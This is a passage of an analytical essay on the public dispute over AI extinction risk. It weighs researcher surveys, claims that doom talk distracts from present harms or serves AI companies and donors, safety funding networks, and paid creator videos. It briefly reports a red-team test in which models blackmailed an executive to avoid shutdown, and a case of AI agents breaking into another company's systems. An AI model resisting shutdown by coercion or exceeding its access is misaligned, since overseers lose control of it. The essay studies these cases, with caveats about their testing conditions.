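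The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a one in twenty chance of happening and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Greenwood could cite the London survey to show that safety organisations don't share the priorities of most AI researchers. Neither survey supports Maréchal's claim of a consensus against the danger.

More recent evidence points towards greater concern. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories know how AI works, though they also have a stake in how governments treat their employers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026)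 reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. But *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found them divided over whether AI could rapidly improve itself and how dangerous that would be.

Greenwood's better point is that knowing how to build something differs from knowing how to keep the public safe from it. People other than engineers helped write the rules for drones. Specialists in accidents, policing, labour law or public health may know more than a machine-learning researcher about how a new technology hurts people, and Grace didn't survey them. That is a good reason for governments to include them when regulating AI, but it doesn't show that they have special knowledge of whether a superintelligent machine is possible.

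### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

Brown has a chapter on why extinction narratives are "counterproductive", and Scientific American reports that critics say these narratives distract society from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. People usually state the distraction claim as if it were obvious, but the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of it in a 2025 *PNAS* paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

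Researchers ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, then asked about both kinds of risk. If warnings of catastrophe distract from immediate harms, as the critics claim, people who had read those warnings should have worried less about harms such as bias and misinformation.

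In the experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about AI's immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with. The experiments had so many participants that they would probably have detected a large drop in that concern, but they could have missed a very small one.

Hoes and Gilardi's result counts strongly against the simplest version of the complaint, that hearing about AI extinction makes ordinary readers stop caring about AI bias. But reading a few headlines in a survey is not much like months of alarming news, and what people say about their worries may not match what they read, fund or vote for. Participants can also worry about two things at once without giving anything up, and polling suggests that the American public does. *Most Americans think artificial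 intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

The experiments don't show whether talk of AI extinction distracts journalists, funders and lawmakers from other subjects. A newspaper has one front page, a foundation has a limited budget, and a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings, so one subject can displace another.

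The podcast includes two small examples from Congress. Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing at the panel. But Maréchal had attended a press conference that Sanders held with union leaders a few weeks earlier, and said he was "really on point" about workers apart from a few phrases about doom. Bender also brought up the AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer had organised, to show that senators had already paid attention to extinction. By her count, one of the nine forums was about it.

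Whether alignment research takes money from research on biased software is harder to judge, because it depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. A grant that Moskovitz and Tuna make for alignment, for example, may take more money from bed nets or farm animal welfare than from research on biased software. A government research agency with a fixed budget for AI might have to choose directly between the two fields.

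The London survey is some evidence against the complaint as it applies to AI researchers. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry, a result O'Donovan and colleagues offer as a corrective to its prominence in media and policy. But the result also means that more than a year of prominent warnings hadn't displaced researchers' other concerns by the summer of 2024. The survey can't show whether those concerns received less money or press coverage than they would have otherwise. To find out, someone would have to follow newspapers, grant programmes and committees over several years, and check whether work on present harms shrank where interest in extinction grew.

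## The objection that warnings serve AI companies and rich donors

Critics who call extinction a distraction usually also ask who gains from the warnings. More of them asked this in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Within days Altman, Amodei and Musk were urging a slowdown, and journalists on the left and the right suspected a sales pitch, a diversion or a bid for monopoly.

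The objection has several versions that lead to different predictions, so evidence against one may not count against another. In the table, "open models" are AI models that anyone can download and run.

| Version | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear advertises the product | Warnings raise sales and share prices | Warnings that cost the speaker money, or that came before there was anything to sell |
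| Fear distracts from liability | Pressure over present harms eases as warnings get louder | Lawsuits and rules on present harms that keep coming |
| Fear wins rules that shut out open models | Companies that warn ask for rules that hurt rivals more than themselves | The same companies paying to prevent regulation |
| Donors have bought a field that agrees with them | Experts who don't need the money worry much less | Similar worry among people whom the donors don't pay |

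### Fear as advertising

An article in Undark called doomsaying "great marketing" because people who think AI could end human existence will also think it important, and a business or school that hasn't adopted it will worry about being left behind. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, called warnings like Coxon's "a tried-and-true way to build market hype". Anxious readers wrote to her after she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon, and some couldn't see how anyone would benefit from saying their own industry might exterminate humanity.

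Those readers had a point. A reputation for power helps to sell software, but a bank choosing a system to handle its accounts doesn't want to hear that the makers may lose control of it. If the warnings were meant as advertising, companies would do better to boast about what their models can do and not mention the dangers.

Share prices are a rough test of this objection. AI stocks fell during the September warnings, as Lennard acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). But a few bad days on the market don't show what anyone intended, and Anthropic's shares weren't yet on sale to the public. *From Carnegie to Claude* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that in October investors still hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion when the company listed, perhaps as early as November. A believer in the hype theory can call the timing of the warnings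 perfect, while a sceptic can answer that few advisers would want a company to announce, weeks before selling shares, that its product might kill people. The valuation doesn't settle the disagreement, since investors had plenty of other reasons to want the shares.

### Ghost stories and present harms

*Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), an essay on the personal blog fromjason.xyz, combines the arguments about distraction and regulation. Its author describes being in Savannah, Georgia, and watching with growing dismay as Green interviews Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Savannah was once a busy slave port, but its tour guides stop at Victorian mansions and tell ghost stories. The author thinks tales of godlike AI let people avoid looking at the damage AI does now, much as the ghost stories let them avoid looking at the city's history of slavery.

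The essay opens with a remark by Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story is being used to hijack attention" from the problem that regulation needs to solve. Whittaker made the remark, which wasn't about Green, to a journalist for "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", an earlier article about the 2023 extinction statement.

The author noticed that Green reads that statement almost word for word in "We've Lost Control of AI" but leaves out "extinction". The omission is a fault in the video, though an odd one if the aim was to frighten people. The author guesses that Green may have wanted viewers worried enough to visit ControlAI's website but not so worried that they asked questions, or may just have been embarrassed. The author also wrongly writes that the extinction statement "is not the document signed by multiple Nobel Prize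 winners". Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed it and won Nobel prizes in 2024.

The essay also quotes Hinton, who told CNN in May 2023 that harms such as AI's use against marginalised people "weren't as existentially serious". Hinton plainly ranked present harms lower, but he had just left Google, so he wasn't protecting an employer from a lawsuit.

Lennard writes that, whatever executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid discussing known harms, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Her argument is hard to refute, because the talk could be convenient even if the risk is real. But if it had distracted officials from known harms, they should have lost interest in them. A month later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms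 minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Nobody knows how many more suits officials would have brought without the talk of existential risk.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies avoid regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. But tobacco companies cast doubt on a danger that scientists had found in their product, while AI companies are announcing one, which would give a regulator who believed them reason to act sooner. Tobacco companies' internal papers later did much to prove the case against them. A memo in which an AI company planned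 to use warnings of extinction to escape lawsuits would be equally damaging.

### Rules that shut out open models

Regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain, is the most plausible corporate motive. Suppose a government requires a licence to train or release a powerful model. Applicants must pay for tests, security and lawyers, which a company worth hundreds of billions can easily afford and a university group can't. Makers of open models have a further problem, because they can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A licence could therefore favour the largest companies even if every condition in it made sense for safety.

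The "God AIs" essay accuses ControlAI of lobbying for licences that would end open models, which compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Byline Times' *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (2026) accuses AI firms of using "unproven extinction warnings" to justify restricting smaller rivals. Strom's *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), written from the right, describes an attempt to create an "industry cartel" that would be too big to fail. Strom thinks Democrats will bail out OpenAI and Anthropic and in return decide what AI presents as reality. Lennard is also suspicious of these two companies, but she blames "fascist billionaires".

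OpenAI's recent conduct fits this theory badly. Its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the first backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Hashim wrote at the time that the group aimed to use money "to discourage AI regulation". The group wanted Congress to override state AI laws without replacing them with an equivalent federal standard. A company trying to frighten the public into demanding rules would be unlikely to seek this.

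The charge is more plausible against Anthropic, which backs Public First, a group that gives money to help elect supporters of AI safety laws. Whether those laws would protect Anthropic from competition depends on their terms, such as whether they exempt small developers and who pays when a model does harm. Critics could make the charge much stronger by comparing the company's requests with the text of the bills.

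### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Alexander answered all three corporate stories and called them "clearly false". His first of three arguments is that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites the survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, as well as Hinton and Bengio. Hinton left Google to speak freely and puts the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10 and 50 per cent. He and Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest in computing, with LeCun, who now runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's fears because he has a company to promote should be equally suspicious of LeCun's lack of concern.

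Alexander also lists people who left AI companies and then warned about AI. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit. Daniel Kokotajlo quit in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too, though Coxon had been at Anthropic for a few months at most. The hype theory has the most trouble explaining people who lose money by warning.

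This argument doesn't quite establish that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander gives no survey figure for company staff to compare with the academics' answers. But it doesn't need that comparison to answer the objection. If companies had invented the danger to make money, we would expect few people with nothing to gain to believe in it, and many do.

The second argument is that company leaders were worried before they had companies. On 27 October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he discussed the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in a conversation whose record is 62 pages long. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories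 form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

This testimony about what executives said in private is evidence against a plot. The people at OpenAI who talked about danger were getting in the way of those who talked about money. But Alexander adds that Brockman's side usually won, which gives the critics a little support, because a company can employ people who are sincerely afraid and still let commercial motives decide what it does, including when it publicises their fears.

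Alexander's third argument is that such plots "would be incredibly dumb". A company that wanted protection from competitors could talk about national security or Chinese rivals, which would give politicians less reason to shut it down. Warnings of extinction invite a ban, and in October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because companies sometimes make foolish plans.

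### Sincere belief that pays

Alexander's evidence is enough to reject the idea that AI companies made up the danger, but executives could still believe in the danger and profit from saying so. The science writer Philip Ball takes this view in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, so successfully that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". Early warnings and costly resignations are consistent with Ball's view, since true believers would act that way.

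Ball's complaint about journalists is fair. They often assumed that people who make AI must know best whether it will kill everyone, and asked little about how Coxon and his colleagues had reached their estimates. The claim that the industry imposed the story is harder to accept. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI.

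The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between the sincere and the self-interested "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported laws that closed American bars on Sundays, Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers because they sold illegal drink. The bootleggers profited however sincere the Baptists were, but that didn't make alcohol harmless. An AI executive can believe his own warnings and also profit from them. A useful test is what he does when belief and profit conflict. Asking for a slowdown that binds every company is weaker evidence of sincerity than slowing down alone, because a general slowdown may preserve the leading company's advantage.

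Josh Marshall, the founder of the American political news site Talking Points Memo, came to the subject as an outsider. The site's article *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published on 6 October 2026, starts from the "bizarre" fact that the AI industry calls its technology both inevitable and quite likely to exterminate humanity within a few years. Marshall noticed that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists were everywhere among both the people building AI and those warning about it, and he called these three groups the "REL nexus".

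A friend objected that strange believers can still be right. Marshall agreed, and two days later he wrote *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* for Talking Points Memo. It discusses a report the friend had sent him from RAND, a think tank with long-standing ties to the American government. Marshall found the report's recommendations sensible, including that developers should show new systems are safe before releasing them and that public institutions should share in the decisions. But its footnotes overwhelmingly cited Bostrom, MacAskill, Yudkowsky, Ord and the institutes around them. He distrusts these people's ethics and reasoning, though he admits he doesn't know who the reliable narrators are.

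Marshall found a real weakness, because a reader who takes RAND's report as independent confirmation of Bostrom's ideas may be counting the same opinion twice. But footnotes can't show whether that opinion is wrong, since later writers cite a field's founders even when the founders were mistaken. Someone in Marshall's position can give more weight to claims that don't require trust in the circle, such as test results that outsiders can reproduce. His own preferred policy hardly depends on Bostrom, since he compares AI with munitions and nuclear power, which governments never left to private experimenters.

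### Counting the donors' money

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This funding helped produce a supply of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The spending is the best evidence for the charge that donors bought a field, although donors who want more research on any neglected problem would do much the same.

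Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has spent years mapping this network. Fortune (2025) reported that by late 2025 she had documented hundreds of groups and traced over $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. David Sacks cited her work when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. In her October 2026 map, she put the total at nearly $3 billion.

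Weiss-Blatt's calculation of the earlier figure helps in interpreting the larger one. In a post saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she starts with two summaries of public data, which give $500 million and $883 million. Neither includes $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, so she adds it to each and gets roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute therefore accounts for more than half of the lower total. Its money came from a cryptocurrency gift Buterin made in 2021, and the institute hasn't necessarily spent it.

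Fortune describes the $1 billion as paying for efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, which includes laboratory work as well as campaigning. Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It would be misleading to count that grant as money spent on persuasion, though research can also persuade people, and some grants pay for lobbying. The "God AIs" essay quotes a news report that puts the lobbying costs of AI safety non-profits at close to $100,000 each for three months. Lobbying figures leave out videos, fellowships and conferences, but they are closer to what most people mean by buying influence.

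A map of one network also leaves out its opponents and the AI companies' own budgets. The nearly $3 billion total therefore measures how much money a group of donors has put behind a cause over many years. It doesn't show how much of the public's worry the money produced, or whether the other side spent more.

The *New York Post* presented a larger and more misleading figure as the spending of "doomers". It came from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, which reported that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the article deceptive even by the *Post*'s standards. Coefficient Giving also funds work on malaria and farm animals, so a great deal of the $5.9 billion almost certainly has nothing to do with AI. The Bull Moose Project's own figure for candidates, political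 groups and AI safety organisations was $611 million, about a tenth as much.

### The money against regulation

Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Brockman, the investor Ron Conway and Andreessen Horowitz. Hashim and Irwin report that by mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million to defeat one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, and had a little over $20 million left. The money spent and the money left total about half of the widely reported $100 million. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted giving. People who quoted the $100 million as spending made the same mistake as those who treat every dollar on Weiss-Blatt's map as propaganda.

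On the other side, a group called Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Another group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian politician who has long worked on AI safety. Hashim and Irwin describe a safety coalition "willing to outspend" its opponent, but these sums alone don't show that it had done so. Hashim and Irwin aren't neutral, since their newsletter, *Transformer*, had helped to stir up the revolt at OpenAI. Some of the safety money came from Anthropic and from employees of both companies, so the critics are right that part of the industry pays to promote regulation, though another part pays to stop it.

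### When funding is evidence

Who paid for a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. If Moskovitz's money made AI risk research false, it would also make the malaria nets it pays for useless. The same reasoning applies to critics of AI risk research, including the founders of Mechanize, whose criticism isn't false just because they earn their living by automating work.

A speaker's funding is fair evidence when listeners can't check a claim and have to rely on the speaker's judgement. Funding also matters when donors choose which questions researchers ask, because researchers may answer all of them honestly but never ask the ones that would embarrass the donor. Undisclosed ties deserve more suspicion than disclosed ones.

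SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety, is a good example. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round and is an observer at its board meetings. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include its rating method. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, adds that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest, though it has issued three downgrades. The downgrades suggest that SaferAI isn't simply favouring its funder, but they can't show what ratings it would have given without these ties. A drug researcher with similar ties would have to declare them for that reason.

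This problem is about to grow. Anthropic has promised a public benefit fund 5 per cent of its shares, a stake that would be worth about $100 billion at the valuation investors hoped for. Stan reports that the next wave of money for AI safety depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* includes Anton Leicht's argument that the field should find more varied funding before newly rich employees of AI companies begin to give. A safety group whose income rises with Anthropic's share price has little reason to exaggerate the danger of Anthropic's models, but it does have reason to prefer remedies the company can accept and to hesitate before recommending a long pause.

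## The dispute over paying creators to make videos about AI risk

When a safety group pays someone to make a video, it raises doubts about the creator's independence, just as a donor's funding raises doubts about a safety group's independence. Viewers may never learn of the payment. In a sponsored video, an outside organisation has paid the creator to make the video or include a message in it. Often the organisation, or a marketing agency working for it, contacts a creator and offers a fee and a brief describing what the video should convey. Creators can also apply for grants with their own ideas. Some briefs specify only a subject, while others supply the words. People who warn about AI and people who promote it both pay for videos, and each side accuses the other of misleading the public.

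### What safety groups pay for

Safety groups went to creators because few people watched the groups' own videos. According to ControlAI's figures in an April 2026 *Washington Post* report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, all the videos on the group's YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. "We've Lost Control of AI", a SciShow episode it sponsored, drew 1.8 million, and another paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told the newspaper that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from creators. One of the resulting videos was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". ControlAI openly calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI on its campaign's home page, *Superintelligent AI*.

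The Future of Life Institute launched a digital media accelerator in 2025 to give grants to creators. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, and its application form listed planned spending of $100,000 a month. Creators propose the projects. Examples in the institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* include a TikTok account for daily AI news, a newsletter that explains research papers, and a short series on jobs by someone who already runs an educational account. The institute requires creators to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", which could mean a spoken announcement or a line in a description that few people open.

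Creators seldom publish what they receive, but Petr Lebedev, who runs the small YouTube channel SciencePetr, has. His appeal for funds, *AI safety YouTube channel*, lists "35k" from the institute and "120k" from BlueDot for three videos promoting BlueDot's courses. If those are dollars, BlueDot paid $40,000 a video. As a reason to give, Lebedev warns donors that chasing a bigger audience would dilute the seriousness that made the channel worth funding. Grants can make creators depend less on clicks and more on their funders.

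Drew Spartz, whose channel Species covers AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot turned to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", because of a detail buried in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "Who is making us anxious about AI?", describes the best-known version of this test. Researchers gave sixteen AI models access to a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Two of the models blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs.

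Huxiu complains that headlines and short videos repeat the 96 per cent figure but leave out the test's conditions. The researchers had deliberately removed almost every legitimate alternative to blackmail. When they removed both the threat of shutdown and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and Anthropic said it had never seen the behaviour in real use. The result is still useful, because a test of this kind is meant to find out what a model does under pressure. But someone who saw only Spartz's title, which he chose to get views, would not have known about these conditions.

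The institute's largest effort is an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. According to Huxiu, the campaign's public relations firm recruits builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, and pays them regardless of how many followers they have. The recruits draft a video to a common framework, revise it, publish it and are paid 10 to 15 working days later. The campaign also spent $1.2 million on advertisements in North Carolina, as much as the accelerator would spend in a year at its planned rate. The campaign's launch announcement quoted Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, so at least part of the campaign concerns harm that AI already does.

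### The Frame Fellowship

The Frame Fellowship trains creators instead of buying individual videos. Its listing for applicants, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production help for eight weeks in San Francisco. One accepted applicant, who appealed for living costs on the fundraising site Manifund, named ControlAI among the fellowship's partners. The organisers picked 11 people from more than 150 applicants for the first round, from January to March 2026. Their own account, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, reports over 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views. That averages about 27,000 views per piece, far fewer than the SciShow episode received.

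Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output during those weeks to AI's impact on society. The rule covered videos about automation at work as well as videos about extinction. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose TikTok audience is about 70 per cent women, posts mostly about jobs. At the closing event in Berkeley, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, encouraged fellows to be blunter. He said that telling strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die" had got them interested.

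The prospect of later funding may influence fellows more than the quota. The organisers report that 60 per cent of the first group went on to get funding or contracts from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and similar groups. A fellow who hoped for either had a reason not to conclude that the danger was exaggerated, even if nobody interfered with the scripts. But many fellows probably already believed the danger was serious. *Meet the Fellows*, which introduces the second group (September to November 2026), lists past involvement in AI safety among the things the organisers looked for. Paying people to say what they already think is less corrupting than paying them to change their minds, though it still gives one opinion more publicity.

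Some people raising money for this work describe attention as a commodity. Mox, one of Frame's organisers, pitched an early version of a creator fellowship as "attention arbitrage", estimating that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 minutes of viewing. At that rate, the institute's $100,000 a month would pay for 200,000 hours of viewing. The estimate doesn't measure whether viewers learned anything or came to agree. Another plan, also on Manifund, was to have more than 100 small creators make 250 to 300 videos, each a personal version of the same research, and reach 10 million views. Someone who saw several of these videos could easily think the creators had reached the same conclusion independently. That possible misunderstanding is a better reason for concern than the amount of money, and disclosing the source of the funding in every video would largely prevent it.

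In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety advertised for a social media manager, at $120,000 to $160,000 a year. In the advertisement, as quoted by Huxiu, the centre called public awareness the biggest single obstacle to progress on AI safety and asked the successful applicant to "build the amplifier network" of creators and people who cut clips from longer videos. Many charities employ someone with similar duties. Huxiu also describes people starting the discussion under videos on cue. The duties it quotes don't include this, since a manager can join a comment section openly under the centre's name.

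### What Hank Green said about his sponsor

Brown and the "God AIs" essay had criticised what Green told viewers in the SciShow episode. ControlAI was publicly known to be the sponsor, and both discussed it at length. In a statement to the *Post*, Green said he wanted to help his viewers understand AI better by exposing them to a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI companies' hype, with Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", and added that he was a very optimistic person and took all of these views seriously.

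ControlAI hadn't bought Green's opinion, because he contradicted his sponsor in a national newspaper. But viewers of a science programme usually assume the presenter believes what he presents, and Green's viewers would have wanted to know about his doubts while they watched. He could fairly answer that losing control of AI is different from AI killing everyone, and that a presenter can explain a serious argument without endorsing it.

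The parts of the statement that the *Post* quoted don't settle who had final say over the script. One detail suggests it wasn't ControlAI. Green dropped the word "extinction" from the 2023 statement, but ControlAI uses that word in the first line of its home page. If ControlAI had dictated the script, it would probably have kept the word, unless it thought a gentler version would work better on a general audience.

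A campaign can also influence a video by supplying the information its maker relies on. The host of *Superintelligent AI*, an interview with Miotti, usually makes videos against people who deny climate change or think vaccines cause autism. He had ended an earlier video about AI by sending viewers to ControlAI. When he introduced Miotti, he mentioned that appeal but not a fee, and he may well have made it unpaid. He told viewers that he knew very little about technology and didn't know exactly what he thought of the danger, then put the common objections to Miotti and mostly accepted the replies. He could have checked a guest's answers about vaccines against settled research, but there is none on superintelligence, and the guest explaining both sides to him was a campaigner.

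One objection was that talk of extinction is hype for AI companies. Miotti, like Alexander, answered that anyone who believed the warnings would want to stop the companies. If Apple started a nuclear weapons programme, he said, nobody would think it was promoting the next iPhone. This is a fair answer to people who think ControlAI works for the industry, but it doesn't help viewers judge whether a creator paid by ControlAI will look hard for weaknesses in its case.

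### Build American AI and Urban Legend

Supporters of the AI industry were also paying creators. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz, who reports on influencers and politics, described one such campaign in WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI*. "Dark money" means political spending by groups that can keep their donors secret. Build American AI, a non-profit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, funded the campaign. SM4, the marketing agency running it, had invited Lorenz to take part, and several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers.

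In the first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American AI. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers on Instagram, posed in front of a flag and said that AI let her focus on what mattered most. She labelled the post an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it. The second phase was about China, and marketing agencies offered fees such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. Build American AI supplied sample lines, including "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", followed by a warning that China could get personal data from the speaker and their children. A creator who used that line would be passing off a client's message as something they had just learned themselves.

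A spokesman for Leading the Future defended the campaign as a way to reach the broadest possible audience, and said that "dark money doomer groups" had spent millions on misinformation. OpenAI told WIRED that it had given no funding or other support to either group. The company described Brockman's donations to the super PAC as personal. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, reported that in June the executive director of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, and that OpenAI again denied being one.

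Obsolete also recounts an investigation in which Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, connected Build American AI to two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posed as someone terrified of AI and replied to a warning about the technology with a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, the "John Doomer" account was a worse deception than hiding a fee, because it misled readers about which side was speaking and they may have judged real safety advocates by it. Earlier, Johnston had caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had done this without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement.

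The largest undisclosed operation became public in November 2026. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell found that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" taken money to promote mostly pro-industry articles over more than a year. The articles ranged from attacks on "doomers" to defences of selling Nvidia's chips to China. Dowdell traced them to Urban Legend, a right-wing marketing firm that pays creators for each click or other action. Most of the posts had no indication that they were advertisements.

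A shortened link in one of these posts sends the reader almost instantly through an address called mycreator.studio, with a code for the creator and the campaign, before it reaches the article. Many of the links also carry a tag naming Urban Legend as the source of the traffic, and links that WIRED traced to the firm in 2022 went through the same address. The firm's terms, from December 2023, promise creators fees for each "conversion", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer". This evidence makes it very probable that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but it is weaker evidence that all 80 received money, as Dowdell acknowledges by writing "likely".

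It is harder to establish who paid Urban Legend. Only one post was labelled as an advertisement, and it named Build American AI. Others promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks. But many of the articles attacked both OpenAI and Anthropic for being "woke", which Brockman is unlikely to have wanted. The firm has many clients, and most of its campaigns have nothing to do with AI. Out of at least two dozen campaigns, three promoted articles that urged caution about AI. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project and so is not neutral in the dispute, but Dowdell published the data, and anyone can follow the links.

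### Hossenfelder's offer

By then Hossenfelder had told her viewers, in a video of 5 September 2026, that somebody had offered her money to say AI would kill everyone. Worrall (2026) reposted the video the next day under her title, *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*.

Two written accounts of the offer differ. Huxiu says that a lobbying firm offered her a high fee and wouldn't name its client. The firm had already written the script, including which papers she should cite and when she should show fear on camera, and would allow few changes. She refused. 4 gravitons' *Everybody Who Isn’t “Viewers Like You”* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog, says instead that she was contacted by effective altruists, who give grants to YouTubers for educational videos about AI risk.

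The difference matters because a grant might have left Hossenfelder free to write what she thought, while a script with stage directions would have had her perform someone else's words. Huxiu gives more detail, but it is careless about Build American AI. It says the group's creators followed a script claiming that safety regulation would make America lose the technology race, whereas the sample lines in WIRED were suggestions about China and didn't mention regulation. Neither account of Hossenfelder's case names the client or the sum, so the case isn't evidence against ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute in particular.

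By Huxiu's account, Hossenfelder said that other people also pay for optimism about AI, likewise with scripts and arguments ready, and that creators disclose very few of these deals. Nobody can check that proportion, since hidden deals are hard to count, but Dowdell's findings suggest that she was right about at least one part of the market. Hossenfelder has sponsors herself, but a company like Brilliant has no obvious interest in her views on AI risk.

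4 gravitons argues that approaching Hossenfelder was a mistake, but that approaching many other YouTubers would have been reasonable. Nobody objects when foundations and government departments pay for children's television, because its makers teach what is already known. Journalists are different, since people rely on them to find things out. Some science YouTubers also teach what is already known, so educational grants suit them. Hossenfelder's audience pays her to judge ideas, including by rating how much nonsense they contain, so she can't accept money from anyone else for those judgments.

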